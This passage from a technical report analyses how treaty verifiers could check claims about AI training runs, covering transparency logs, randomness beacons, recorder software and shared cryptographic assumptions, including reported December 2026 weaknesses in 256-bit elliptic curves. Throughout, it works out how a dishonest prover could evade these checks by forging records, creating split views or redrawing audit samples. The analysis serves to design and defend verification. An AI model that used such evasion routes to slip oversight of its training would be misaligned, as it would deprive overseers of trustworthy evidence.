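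Any two groups of k witnesses chosen from the same n share at least 2k − n members. A split view requires each shared member to sign both trees, so it takes at least 2k − n corrupt witnesses. Raising k makes a split view harder but makes the log easier to block, because n − k + 1 witnesses can block it by refusing to sign. Möller calculates that for a rule to be safe whenever k witnesses are honest, k must be more than two-thirds of n, which means four out of five witnesses.

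| Signatures required | Corrupt witnesses needed for a split view | Refusals needed to block the log |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | 3 |

In the running example, a split view helps a prover that has stolen a chip's signing key and can sign false records. If 100 of the 10,000 records are false, the beacon has about a 4.7% chance of missing them all. With two signed trees, each containing different false records, the prover can wait for the beacon and show the verifier a tree whose false records were all missed, which raises its chance of avoiding detection to about 9%. With two corrupt witnesses, it could prepare three trees, for a chance of about 13%.

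If the prover's state appoints three of the five witnesses, those appointees can supply all three signatures. The prover then no longer has to guess which segments will be selected. It can wait for the beacon value, run only the selected segments honestly, and have the three witnesses backdate their signatures.

If the verifier's state appoints three of the signers, the prover cannot collect enough signatures without at least one of them. But those three can also block an honest claim by refusing to sign.

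Seven witnesses, two from each state and three neutral, would be enough if the log required five signatures. Neither state could then create a split view or block the log without corrupting a neutral witness. Five witnesses, two from each state and one neutral, would not be enough. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the prover's two witnesses are more than enough to create a split view, and under a 4-of-5 rule, either state can block the log.

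These numbers hold only if all readers use the same list of witnesses. If two states drew up lists with no members in common, an operator could show each list's witnesses a different tree without corrupting any of them.

A treaty verifier can protect itself more simply by obtaining the closed root directly and storing it before the beacon publishes. The prover then can't switch trees, whoever the witnesses are. Witnesses would still be useful to other members of the treaty, who would otherwise have to trust the two states about which root came first.

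Conflicting roots can result from accidents as well as fraud. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of which were fatal to the log. In four of them, the log signed inconsistent roots. He traces most of the 23 to the way operators built their software and storage, two to cosmic rays, and one to a security compromise. According to the Transparency.dev summary of his talk, a log cannot recover after signing an inconsistent root. To rival states, such an accident would look exactly like an attempted split view, so an agreement would need a way to investigate it and start a new log.

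### Someone has to read the log

A certificate authority vouches for websites' keys and can vouch for the wrong key. Logging makes the mistake public, but the website's owner still has to notice it.

Between February 2024 and August 2025, the certificate authority Fina issued twelve unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address Cloudflare uses for a public service. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) says the company, which runs transparency logs itself, learned of the certificates from outside reports and has no evidence that anyone exploited them. According to iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*, Cloudflare admitted that its alerts did not work for certificates issued to numerical addresses, that it filtered alerts poorly, and that it had not turned them on for all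 its domains.

The log in the running example would be much easier to read. The verifier can download all 10,000 entries, rebuild the tree with about 20,000 hashes, and check that every record comes from a listed chip and that no segment number is missing or repeated. It can't see the data behind the hashes, and its software will find only the problems it was written to detect.

Chrome's engineers also monitor the logs themselves, using a tool that tests whether the logs are available, remain consistent and include the certificates their operators promised to include (Acer, 2025, *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*). The engineers aim to respond to problems within 24 hours. A treaty log would need someone to monitor it in the same way.

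Publishing the log exposes information that the prover may want to keep private. Laurie and colleagues warn that certificate logs can reveal domain names that outsiders would not otherwise discover. A training log would similarly show how many segments the prover ran and when.

### Someone has to keep the data

The log holds only hashes, so the prover has to keep the data it needs to prove the selected segments. The replay method in *Trusting What You Cannot See* stored between 179 and 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples with a 14-billion-parameter model. If each of the 10,000 segments covered that many examples, the total would be about 1.8 to 3 petabytes. The prover can store fewer states and recompute the rest, but the recomputed states must produce exactly the recorded hashes, which requires deterministic computation and consistent hardware and software.

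If a verifier excuses missing data, the prover can cheat by reporting a disk failure whenever the beacon selects a false segment. Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification of Nondeterministic Compound AI*, instead sets a deadline in a protocol for checking AI workflows, which chain together calls to language models, searches and other tools. If the party that ran a step does not supply the data behind its logged hashes in time, the result is "unavailable", which has the same consequence as a failed check. The protocol cannot distinguish a refusal from a network failure or a mistake by the challenger. The same rule in a treaty would protect the verifier, but an honest prover with a broken disk could be accused of cheating.

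Somebody also has to preserve the log. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) scheduled the shutdown of the older logs run by Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority, for February 2026. *An update on Google-hosted Mirrors* (Boneff, 2026) announced that Google was turning off its copies of old logs, which remain available from the Internet Archive. A treaty verifier can avoid depending on others to preserve the log by keeping its own copy of all 10,000 entries.

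### What never reaches the log

Certificate Transparency discourages omissions by making unlogged certificates less useful. Chrome expects a certificate to come with signed receipts from logs, and its policy required certificate authorities to log every certificate they issue from June 15, 2026, according to DigiCert. Unlogged AI training carries no equivalent penalty, because the model works just as well.

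Receipts are also much less useful in the running example than in certificate logging. If a certificate log accepts an entry and then leaves it out, anyone who has the receipt can prove it. Six of the failures that Ayer counts were of this kind. In the running example, the prover submits the entries and holds the receipts, and it would have little reason to report the loss of an entry that embarrassed it.

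Within a run, the chain of segments gives some protection. If the prover removes a segment, the next one no longer starts where the one before it ends, but the proofs expose this only if the beacon selects that next segment. The recording program could also number its records with a counter, though this relies on the chip as well as the program. DDRop, which makes a processor keep using old data, might let a prover reset the counter. The claim doesn't cover a separate run that never enters the log, and finding one would take other evidence, such as taps on the data centre's network.

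### Training Witnesses and its recorder

*Training Witnesses* shows that a good recorder can help a verifier considerably, but the recorder must then withstand attacks. The paper's "witnesses" are certificates about a training run, unrelated to log witnesses. At every update, the recorder, a program on the trainer's machine, logs a hash of the data and short fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state before and after. Each record includes the hash of the previous record and a signature from a single-use key.

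The program then randomly selects about 1% of updates and reruns them to check the results. The trainer has to commit to each update before learning whether it will be rerun. The verifier trusts that the hashing steps, which take little compute, are correct, instead of trusting the whole training run. For a model of about 2 billion parameters, the system slowed training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%.

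A false update that a replay would expose still has a 99% chance of not being selected for replay. A hundred such updates would all escape about 37% of the time, and 500 would all escape less than 1% of the time. The mathematical guarantee is weaker against changes to the weights that leave the fingerprint intact, because the replay then depends on comparing one randomly chosen weight. The paper's team tried to construct such changes for a 100-million-parameter model, and the fingerprint caught every attempt the paper reports.

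The hashing steps take little compute, but they run on the trainer's own machine. The formal proofs assume a secure link to the recording program, such as a zkVM. To save time, the working system instead uses an obfuscated program with hidden keys, and assumes that the trainer cannot forge its behaviour, extract its code or alter it undetected. A state could study that program indefinitely. The program also shares a Python interpreter with the trainer's code, behind defences the paper calls "best-effort". A long-lived root key authenticates each session, so anyone who stole it could start a false record.

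The verifier must also allow only one registered attempt for each run and count an abandoned attempt as a failure. Otherwise, the trainer could keep restarting until the random draws missed its false updates. The verifier needs the complete starting state as well, which is harmless if training begins from random numbers. If training begins from an existing model, the prover would have to hand over that model's weights.

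### Two premises that a log does not enforce

Alimoğlu's protocol also logs hashes of an AI system's work. He acknowledges that it relies on two premises that are assumed "rather than enforced". The first is that the party running the workflow chose the comparison method and threshold before it saw the output. Otherwise, it could choose a threshold loose enough to let its own result pass. The second is that the identifier attached to a record describes the job that actually ran. Otherwise, the party could log one run under two names. Closing either gap requires a signed statement, made in advance, from whoever requested the work.

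The running example meets part of the first premise. The prover commits to its code and data before training, but it would also have to commit to any rounding tolerance. The second premise would matter if a treaty limited computing power. A prover could log one permitted run twice, doubling the chip-hours it accounts for, and use the extra chip-hours for something else. Random numbers in the hashes would make the duplicates look unrelated. The verifier could issue a unique number for each run and require the recording program to include it, but the verifier would still rely on that program to ensure that no two numbers refer to the same work.

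In a test, Alimoğlu had a disconnected recorder sign two conflicting continuations of its log and disclose only one. The public record stayed consistent, and nothing revealed the other branch. A recorder could also drop an unfavourable result before submitting it and leave no trace. He suggests having witnesses sign and share the recorder's latest state, which would expose a hidden branch if at least one witness was honest and reachable.

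### Rows for the tally

The table of trust assumptions has no row for an honest log operator, because the witnesses or the verifier's own copy of the root protect against a dishonest one. The log and its witnesses also rely on a signature algorithm that other layers may use.

| Row | Assumption | Protects | Evidence as of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Fewer than 2k − n witnesses on the agreed list are corrupt | Soundness | One corrupt witness defeats a 3-of-5 rule |
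| L2 | The verifier stores the closed root before the beacon publishes | Soundness | Easy to arrange between two states |
| L3 | Somebody checks every entry and acts on problems | Soundness | Cloudflare missed twelve certificates |
| L4 | The recorder logs every segment once and truthfully | Soundness | Training Witnesses relies on obfuscated software for this |
| L5 | The parties fix the code, data, tolerance and run numbers in advance | Soundness | Alimoğlu's protocol assumes similar premises without enforcing them |
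| L6 | The prover keeps the data behind every entry | Honest claims | Could require petabytes of storage |
| L7 | The log and at least k witnesses stay in service | Honest claims | Certificate logs have had five outages lasting several days |
| L8 | The number and timing of entries give away nothing important | Secrecy | Certificate logs reveal domain names |

Provided that the verifier treats missing data as a failed check, the soundness formula is:

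sound if H and (L1 or L2) and L3 and L4 and L5

L4 overlaps with T3 in the hardware rows, because the recording program inside the chip decides what reaches the log.

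## Randomness beacons

Once the log has closed, the prover cannot change its 10,000 records, but it has the resources to prove only some of them. The verifier can infer things about the rest from a random sample, but only if the prover could not predict the sample or keep redrawing it until it got a convenient one.

### What a sample of 300 can catch

Suppose a fraction f of the segments is false. A segment picked at random is genuine with probability 1 − f, so k independent picks are all genuine with probability (1 − f)^k. One false segment in the sample is enough for the verifier to reject the claim, so the chance of detection is

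1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of the segments are false and the verifier checks 300, it misses all the false ones with probability 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so it detects the fraud about 95% of the time. This formula allows the same segment to be picked twice. If the 300 segments are all different, the chance of missing the fraud is 4.7%, as in the split-view example.

The length of the run hardly affects this result. If a prover falsified 1% of a million segments, checking 300 would catch it about as often. The number of segments the prover needs to falsify matters more. Ten false segments among 10,000 would escape 300 checks 74% of the time, and the verifier would have to check about 2,600 to catch them with 95% probability. Diverting a large share of the chips to another model would require falsifying many segments, but training briefly on a small forbidden data set might require only a few.

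Stronger proofs do not change these odds. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) describes a system for checking the answers of language models. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the provider commits to the values at the boundaries between 163 chunks of the computation, then proves the first chunk, the last, and three random ones from the 161 in between. A single false chunk in the middle has a 1.9% chance of being selected. Spot checks are much more effective in hash-based proofs because a Reed-Solomon code spreads any error over a large part of a long list. A training log has no such redundancy, so one false segment remains one false entry in 10,000.

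Repeated audits help if each draws a new sample. Lim and Yong calculate that 37 independent audits of the same false chunk would together have a 50% chance of finding it, and 160 would have a 95% chance. Their system can pack several users' requests into one proof, but those requests share one sample, so they count as one audit.

### Free retries

All these figures hold only if the prover did not know the sample in advance. If it did, it would run only the selected segments honestly, and the chance of detection would fall from 95% to zero.

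A prover that cannot predict the sample may still be able to redraw it in private. One attempt with 1% of segments false escapes with probability 4.9%. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts escapes is

1 − (1 − 0.049)^20 ≈ 63%

Retries are easiest when the sample comes from a hash of the log's root, because the prover can compute the sample before it reveals the root. If the sample includes a false segment, the prover changes the random number inside one record, which gives a new root and a new sample. Each such change takes about 14 hashes to update the tree. In the running example, the prover must also sign the changed record, which it can do if it has already forged records with a stolen chip key.

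Lim and Yong tried the same attack on their own system, using the small language model GPT-2. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop, because the attacker only has to recommit to one altered boundary, without rerunning the model. Twenty attempts would take a quarter of a second. A prover that made 2^40 attempts could expect to find a sample of 300 segments that missed every false one, even if nearly 9% of the run was false.

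Slower kinds of retry work even when the randomness comes from an outside source. As with *Training Witnesses*, a prover could keep restarting until it got a lucky draw, or register several versions of a run and submit the one with the best draw. Lim and Yong therefore require a service to record exactly one commitment for each request before any challenge is available, and to tie every retry to the original request.

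### The record must come first

The timing assumption is that the prover fixes its commitment before the random value exists. This is stricter than requiring the commitment before the value is published, because a spy could read a value that sits on an operator's server for an hour before publication.

*OVIG* computes its audit seed by hashing the commitment to the final model, the root of the saved training states, and a block hash or beacon value that becomes available only after the provider has posted the other two. The provider therefore can't predict the seed when it posts them. Including the root also limits the damage if the block hash or beacon value leaks early. The provider would then have to search by trial and error for a root that produces a convenient sample, whereas if the sample depended on the leaked value alone, it would know at once which segments to run honestly.

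The verifier needs evidence of whether the prover's commitment became binding before the beacon published its value. Lim and Yong point out that a timestamp on the beacon's value does not show when the commitment became binding. A verifier that has stored the closed root itself knows the order first-hand.

The parties must also settle everything else about the draw in advance. *A Reference for Randomness Beacons* (Kelsey, Brandão and colleagues, 2019) advises users to name the beacon, the exact time of the value, the program that turns it into a sample, and what happens if the beacon fails. In the running example, the program could hash the seed with 1, 2, 3 and so on, divide each result by 10,000, keep the remainder, and skip repeats until it had 300 segments. This makes some numbers slightly more likely than others, but with a 512-bit hash the bias is below 2^-128. Leaving the time open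 is a bigger danger. If a beacon publishes every minute and the prover can choose any value from a 20-minute window, it has 20 draws and a 63% chance of escape.

### Who supplies the value

The simplest beacon has a single operator, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes 512 random bits every 60 seconds. NIST signs and time-stamps each value and includes the hash of the previous one, so that it cannot rewrite past values unnoticed. According to NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons*, each value combines the output of at least two random number generators, and one of the beacon's generators works by detecting photons.

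Outsiders can check the signatures and the chain of hashes, but they cannot check how the operator produced the numbers or whether it kept them secret. Kelsey and colleagues call these unverifiable requirements "beacon promises". An operator can include outside information that nobody could have known earlier. This proves that it did not compute the values far in advance, but a few minutes' warning is enough for a prover that has not yet closed its log. A corrupt operator could also compute many candidate values and publish one that selects convenient segments. China could hardly rely on an American government agency as the only source of randomness for checking an American claim.

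The drand network divides this power among many operators. Its nodes, run by a group called the League of Entropy, jointly generate a key, and each holds a share of it. In every round each node produces a partial signature, and anyone can combine enough of these into a complete signature, which supplies the random value. drand's *Security Model* requires a threshold of more than half the nodes. Each round has only one valid value, so even a corrupt majority cannot steer the result, but it can calculate every future value without leaving a trace. The signatures also depend on an elliptic curve, which adds a hardness assumption.

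The operators regularly replace their shares so that an attacker who has stolen a few must start again. Replacing shares doesn't change the underlying key or the future values, so it doesn't help once an attacker has enough shares to reach the threshold. The network would then have to generate a new key.

An attacker can also learn the value slightly before everyone else without controlling a majority. If it disables nearly half the nodes, its own share may become the last one needed, which lets it decide when to release the value. It can also stop the network by withholding that share. Seeing the value early does no harm in the running example if the log closed well before the scheduled round, but it would be dangerous if the prover could add records until the value appeared. The network is dependable in ordinary operation, and League of Entropy's *DRAND network status* shows no downtime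 over a 90-day period.

Two states might prefer to run a similar network themselves. Suppose it had seven nodes, two from each state and three neutral, with a threshold of four. The prover's state would have to corrupt two neutral nodes to predict or block the values. If the threshold were raised to five, it would have to corrupt all three neutral nodes to predict the values, but only one to block them.

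The states could also use commit-and-reveal instead of a network. Each chooses a random number and publishes a commitment to it. After both commitments are public, each reveals its number, and a hash of the two becomes the seed. Neither state can adapt its number to the other's, but whichever reveals last learns the result first and can refuse to continue. *RANDGENER* (2023), which like other work on beacons calls this a last-revealer attack, notes that it can bias the output. If every refusal led to a new draw, the prover could again retry without penalty.

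*Commit-Reveal²* (Lee and Gee, 2025) uses a second layer of commitments to randomise the order in which participants reveal, so that an attacker cannot arrange to be last. This helps less with only two participants, since one of them must be last. A treaty can use a simpler remedy because the parties have different roles. The verifier reveals first, when it cannot yet know the result and has nothing to gain by refusing. The prover reveals second, and a refusal counts as a failed check. The drawback is that an honest prover also fails if it loses its number in a computer failure.

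Another remedy is a verifiable delay function, a calculation with many steps that each depend on the one before. Extra processors do not speed it up, but anyone can check the answer quickly. In some designs, the other participants can use one to recover a number that someone refuses to reveal. *RANDGENER* warns that the person who withheld the number still learns the result long before everyone else. This head start matters in a lottery that is still selling tickets, but not in an audit whose log has already closed.

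The states could instead pass the combined numbers through a delay function and use only the output. If they had ten minutes to reveal their numbers and the calculation took a day, the last participant could not know the result in time unless its hardware was 144 times as fast as expected. The states must therefore trust that nobody has secretly built such hardware, as well as trusting the mathematics. *Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons* (2026) cites designs for special hardware that speeds up these calculations, and a state could build its own. However, an arms inspector can wait longer for a result than a blockchain that needs a new value every few seconds.

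Finally, the verifier could choose the 300 segments with its own random number generator after receiving the root. The verifier then has to trust only that generator and the security of the computer that runs it, but the prover has more reason to object. Kelsey and colleagues warn that an auditor with inside help could secretly choose a sample with too many or too few faults. For example, if a spy reported that a disk failure had destroyed the data for one segment, the verifier could select that segment and accuse an honest prover of cheating.

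Other countries would not know whether the choice was random either. A public source of randomness solves this problem. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) applies this solution in a system for proving that training protected people's privacy. With trusted public randomness, its protocols leave a record that anyone can inspect.

### When one honest source is enough

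When no single source of randomness is fully trusted, several can be combined. Suppose two parties pick a segment by each choosing a number from 0 to 9,999, adding the two, and taking the remainder after dividing by 10,000. If one party chooses its number at random and the other fixes its own without knowing that number, every result is equally likely. This holds however the second party chooses, so one honest source is enough.

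The guarantee disappears if the dishonest party can see the honest number before choosing its own. If the honest number is 6,200, it can choose 3,801 to select segment 1 (since 10,001 leaves a remainder of 1). Hashing the numbers together prevents it from working backwards, but it can still try a million values of its own and keep the best. Adding a corrupt source that contributes last can therefore make the result worse than using the honest source alone.

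The format that Kelsey and colleagues propose prevents this by having every beacon value include a commitment to a random number that the operator will reveal in its next value. A user collects the commitments from two beacons before either reveals its number, then checks the numbers against the commitments and hashes them together. NIST's beacon could also be combined with drand if NIST published its commitment before the chosen drand round. Neither could then adapt its output to the other's, because NIST would already have committed to its number and each drand round has only one possible value.

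A corrupt beacon operator can still withhold its value. Kelsey and colleagues tell users to abandon the attempt if either beacon misses a value, so an operator who sees the other number in time can veto the result. Using the veto once would raise the prover's chance of escape from 4.9% to 9.6%, and unlimited vetoes would make escape almost certain. The treaty could instead specify that if one source fails, the remaining source decides alone. A corrupt operator could then choose between only two samples, one with its contribution and one without.

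Combining the beacon's output with a number chosen by the verifier would protect the verifier even if the prover controlled the beacon, while an honest beacon would stop the verifier from steering the choice. The verifier would commit to its number before the beacon published and reveal it afterwards. Because the verifier could block the result by refusing to reveal its number, the treaty could say that a verifier that refuses loses the right to reject the claim.

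### Using a hash instead of a beacon

Many proof systems avoid outside randomness by hashing the prover's commitments to choose the sample. This is the Fiat-Shamir transform, which relies on the random-oracle idealisation. It needs no operator or waiting, and anyone can repeat the calculation years later. But the prover can retry in private, so the sample must be large enough to withstand a huge number of attempts. To keep a 95% chance of catching 100 false segments after 2^64 attempts, the verifier in the running example would have to check about 3,750 of the 10,000 segments, compared with 300 with a beacon and a single attempt.

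FlashProve-Next, the system for checking commercial AI answers, offers both methods. At its default threshold of 50%, k samples from a pool all miss the fraud with probability at most 2^-k, so the chance that any of Q attempts succeeds is at most Q × 2^-k. Song allows this to use up half of the total error target ε and reserves the rest for other failures, which gives

k = log₂ Q + log₂(1/ε) + 1

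The hash-based mode allows for 2^64 attempts and has a target error of 2^-40, so it needs 64 + 40 + 1 = 105 samples from each of the three pools, or 315 in all. The mode with an external seed allows for 2^30 attempts and has a target error of 2^-20, so it needs 30 + 20 + 1 = 51 samples per pool, or 153 in all.

An external seed does not provide the same protection for half the work. An error of 2^-20 is about one in a million, while 2^-40 is about one in a trillion. The table shows the two changes separately, using sample counts from Song summed over the three pools.

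| Attempts allowed | Error target 2^-20 | Error target 2^-40 |
|---|---|---|
| 2^30 | 153 | 213 |
| 2^64 | 255 | 315 |

If both cases use the stricter target, the smaller cap on attempts reduces the total from 315 samples to 213. The cap holds only if the customer or an auditor stores the provider's commitment before releasing an unpredictable seed, and checks that the final proof uses both. Otherwise, the provider can make more than 2^30 attempts. By the same formula, a treaty that actually limited the provider to one attempt would need 41 samples per pool for an error of 2^-40, or 123 in all.

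An external seed protects only the choice of sample. The succinct arguments still derive their internal challenges from hashes, and Song warns that a prover can settle on one favourable sample and use its remaining attempts on the internal challenges. Even with a perfect beacon, designers therefore cannot safely weaken the proofs.

### Rows for the tally

| Row | Assumption | Protects | Evidence as of late 2026 |
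|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | At least one source's value stays unknown to the prover until the root is fixed | Soundness | A corrupt drand majority could predict every value; the verifier can add its own number |
| B2 | The prover cannot steer the result by contributing last or withholding a value | Soundness | Advance commitments prevent the former; withholding needs a rule |
| B3 | Each training run gets only one draw | Soundness | Twenty draws raise the chance of escape from 4.9% to 63% |
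| B4 | The parties fix the sources, the time and the selection program in advance | Soundness | Easy to write into an agreement |
| B5 | Any violation that matters takes at least 100 false segments | Soundness | Ten false segments would escape 74% of the time |
| B6 | The sources publish on time | Honest claims | drand reported no downtime over 90 days; an attack could halt it |
| B7 | The verifier cannot steer the choice towards segments that the prover cannot prove | Honest claims | Fails if the verifier chooses alone |

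For soundness:

sound if B1 and B2 and B3 and B4 and B5

Here "sound" allows for a soundness error of 4.7%, the chance that an honest draw misses all 100 false segments. This figure is calculated, as is the 2^-40 error of a succinct argument, but it is about 50 billion times as large. B1 also depends on L2 from the log's rows, because a verifier that has not stored the root cannot tell whether the prover fixed the root before the value appeared.

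## Assumptions that several layers share

Most of the layers need a secure signature algorithm, but none of their tables lists it, because it does not belong to any one layer. Lists organised by layer make such assumptions easy to miss. The engineers who review the chips and the beacon check different signature schemes, and they have little reason to notice that both schemes depend on the same mathematics.

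A second table, with a row for each assumption and a column for each layer, shows these overlaps. The analyst writes down the exact algorithm, company or program that each layer uses, then puts related entries in the same row. A row for all signatures would be too broad, since some signature schemes have nothing mathematical in common, but a row for just the elliptic curve P-256 may be too narrow, since one discovery could break several curves.

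| Row | Assumption | Hardware | Proofs | Log | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Nobody can compute private keys on 256-bit elliptic curves | Intel attestations | Pairing-based proofs | Most log and witness signatures | drand |
| H | Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash | Software measurements, record hashes | Links to the logged data | Merkle tree | Commitments to random numbers |
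| S2 | No company or government controls parts of several layers | Chip vendors | – | Witnesses | Beacon operators |
| S3 | The verifier's program carries out every check | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| S4 | No relevant chips lie outside the monitored sites | – | – | – | – |

An assumption whose row has entries in several columns may be a single point of failure. To test it, the analyst supposes the assumption is false, crosses out everything in the layers that depends on it, and checks whether the claim is still sound. This method misses S4, whose row is empty because no layer uses it, even though much of what the verifier wants to conclude depends on it.

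### Where the layers use elliptic curves

A private key on an elliptic curve is a number s, and the public key is the point sG. Anyone who can work out s from sG can sign as the owner. P-256 has about 2^256 points, and the best published attack takes about 2^128 steps, the square root of that number. ecdlp.live's *How fast can you break an elliptic curve?* gives 2^126 steps for the curve behind Ed25519 signatures and 2^192 for the larger P-384.

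| Part of the stack | Cryptography | Relies on a 256-bit curve? |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX and TDX attestations | Signatures on P-256 | Yes |
| AMD SEV-SNP attestations | Signatures on P-384, RSA certificates | No |
| NVIDIA GPU attestations | Signatures on P-384 | No |
| Pairing-based proofs | Usually BN254 or BLS12-381 | Yes |
| Halo 2 in Zcash | Pallas and Vesta curves | Yes |
| Hash-based proofs | Hashes only | No |
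| Certificate Transparency logs | Usually signatures on P-256 | Yes |
| Sigsum logs | Ed25519 signatures | Yes |
| Merkle trees, inclusion and consistency proofs | Hashes only | No |
| drand | Usually BLS12-381 | Yes |
| NIST's beacon | RSA signatures | No |

Here, "256-bit" loosely describes groups of about 2^254 to 2^256 points. BLS12-381 is included because its group has about 2^255 points; the 381 in its name is the length in bits of each point's coordinates. A rack with Intel processors stays in the row even though NVIDIA uses a larger curve, because a GPU's report is only as trustworthy as the CPU's.

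### What happened in December 2026

On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer algorithms meant to withstand even quantum computers, saying that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in current use. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called the discovery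 new and valid.

None of them named the affected algorithm, described the method or said what resources an attack would require. The companies are also withholding the exact dates of the discoveries, and Whitehouse declined to say whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred within hours that the weaknesses concern 256-bit elliptic curves. He based this on a list of algorithms that the NSA wanted operators to look for in their systems. The list covered pairing-based cryptography, the family of signatures that includes Ed25519, and every elliptic curve except P-384 and P-521, but not RSA. Valsorda also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because no agency had reported a major advance in quantum hardware.

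The list is weaker evidence than it looks, because the NSA could have written much the same one a year earlier. It gave examples of algorithms that the agency's standing recommendations do not approve, and the NSA had dropped P-256 from those recommendations in 2015, as AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026) notes. Google's announcement the next day is stronger evidence, because companies seldom give the whole web only fifteen weeks' notice to stop using a curve they consider sound. *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) said that from March 15, 2027, Google's browser will stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256 keys. According to Krajčovič, in *Čo vieme o oslabení eliptických kriviek*, Microsoft will remove P-256 root certificates from Windows even earlier, on February 23.

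Other accounts are second-hand. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, writes that a reliable source told him P-256 was broken, and notes that cryptographers call an algorithm broken if it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can exploit it. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, passes on speculation that an N-bit curve offers only N/3 bits of security instead of N/2. Krajčovič links this figure to the mathematician Alfred Menezes and treats it as a probable but unconfirmed explanation. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the writer Marin Ivezic, whose unnamed sources told him that the lab would need at least six months to demonstrate an attack, which would put a demonstration around June 2027 at the earliest.

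The N/3 rumour is at least specific enough to calculate with.

| Curve | Best published attack | If the rumour is true |
|---|---|---|
| P-256 | 2^128 steps | 2^85 steps |
| Curve behind Ed25519 | 2^126 steps | 2^85 steps |
| P-384 | 2^192 steps | 2^128 steps |

An attack on P-256 would take about 7 trillion times less computation, while P-384 would have the 128-bit security that P-256 was supposed to have. This would explain why the NSA still accepts P-384. But the rumour fits the advisory so neatly that it could also have started as someone's attempt to explain it.

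Pairing-based curves are harder to judge. Mathematicians proved in the 1990s that an attack which treats points as meaningless labels, and only adds them by the curve's rule, needs about the square root of the group size in steps. Any faster attack must use the points' coordinates. On P-256, the coordinates and the group size both have 256 bits, but on BLS12-381 the coordinates have 381 bits and the group size has 255. The rumoured formula could therefore mean 2^85 steps if it depends on the group size, or 2^127 if it depends on the coordinates. The usual security proofs don't settle this, because they leave out attacks that use coordinates.

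A published result points in the same direction but doesn't estimate how much computation an attack would take. kjfriedo's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* describes an October preprint by researchers in Bochum, which gives an algorithm that finds private keys on b-bit curves in 2^O(b/(log b)^(1/4)) steps, where O hides an unknown constant. For very large curves, this is faster than every earlier general method. But (log b)^(1/4) is only about 1.68 for a 256-bit curve and 1.71 for a 384-bit one, so at practical sizes any speedup depends almost entirely on the constant, which the preprint does not give.

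The US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" from the discovery. Whitehouse also said that there was no immediate threat and that he did not expect criminals to be able to use it. He placed the discovery in "the domain of national security", where AI treaties also belong. *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* (2026) quotes two Mozilla cryptographers who had not seen the discovery but thought it could pose an "immediate but narrow threat" to valuable targets if a well-equipped state used it. AI verification fits that description, because a prover with a national AI programme is a well-equipped state and a key that could certify a false training record is a valuable target.

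The two sides of a treaty would also have different information. The US government has the companies' reports, and Britain heard of the discovery through classified channels. If the United States were the prover, it would have a good idea of how weak these curves are, while a Chinese verifier would be relying on blog posts.

### Which layers would fail together

Suppose the running example uses Intel processors, pairing-based proofs, a log with ordinary signatures, and drand as its only source of randomness. Suppose also that the prover can compute private keys on all the 256-bit curves involved.

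The prover starts with the public key in Intel's root certificate, which is valid until the end of 2049. If it derives the matching private key, it can certify chips that do not exist or issue new keys in the name of chips on the inspectors' list. Seals and guards do not prevent this, because the prover never has to open a machine.

The proofs also fail if the prover can compute discrete logarithms. The KZG ceremony publishes sG, and such a prover can compute s from it, even if the verifier took part in the ceremony and destroyed its own secret number.

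drand's public key is also a point on a curve. Its private key, which no single operator holds, would give the prover every future random value. And in the log, the prover could sign as the operator and all the witnesses, and so produce as many closed logs as it liked. The log is the one layer with a working backup. If the verifier has stored the closed root itself, the prover cannot replace the entries without breaking the hash function.

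A prover would need only a few resource-intensive computations to do all this. In *Where else does P-256 live?*, Hurst (2026) argues that a key is more worth attacking the more it signs for and the longer it lives. Chrome decided to act first against certificate authorities and leave individual websites' keys alone for now, from which he infers that the attack is resource-intensive. In the running example, needing substantial resources to attack each key gives little protection, because Intel's root key, the ceremony secret and the drand key each cover the whole run.

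int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) asks what an attacker must have besides the public key. If the answer is a large number of signatures from one device, the prover can have its own chips produce them, though it could not get them from Intel's root key. If the answer is a huge table that somebody has to compute once, the same table might serve for every key on the curve.

Replacing the cryptography in only one layer would not save the claim. The table applies when the verifier has stored the root. In the last two rows, the verifier also adds its own random number and commits to it with a hash.

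| Proofs | Source of the sample | What the prover can do if 256-bit curves fail |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing-based | drand alone | Forge everything, or predict the sample |
| Hash-based | drand alone | Predict the 300 segments, run those honestly, and forge attestations for the rest |
| Pairing-based | drand and the verifier's number | Forge proofs for whichever segments come up |
| Hash-based | drand and the verifier's number | Forge attestations, but with 100 false segments it would escape only 4.7% of the time |

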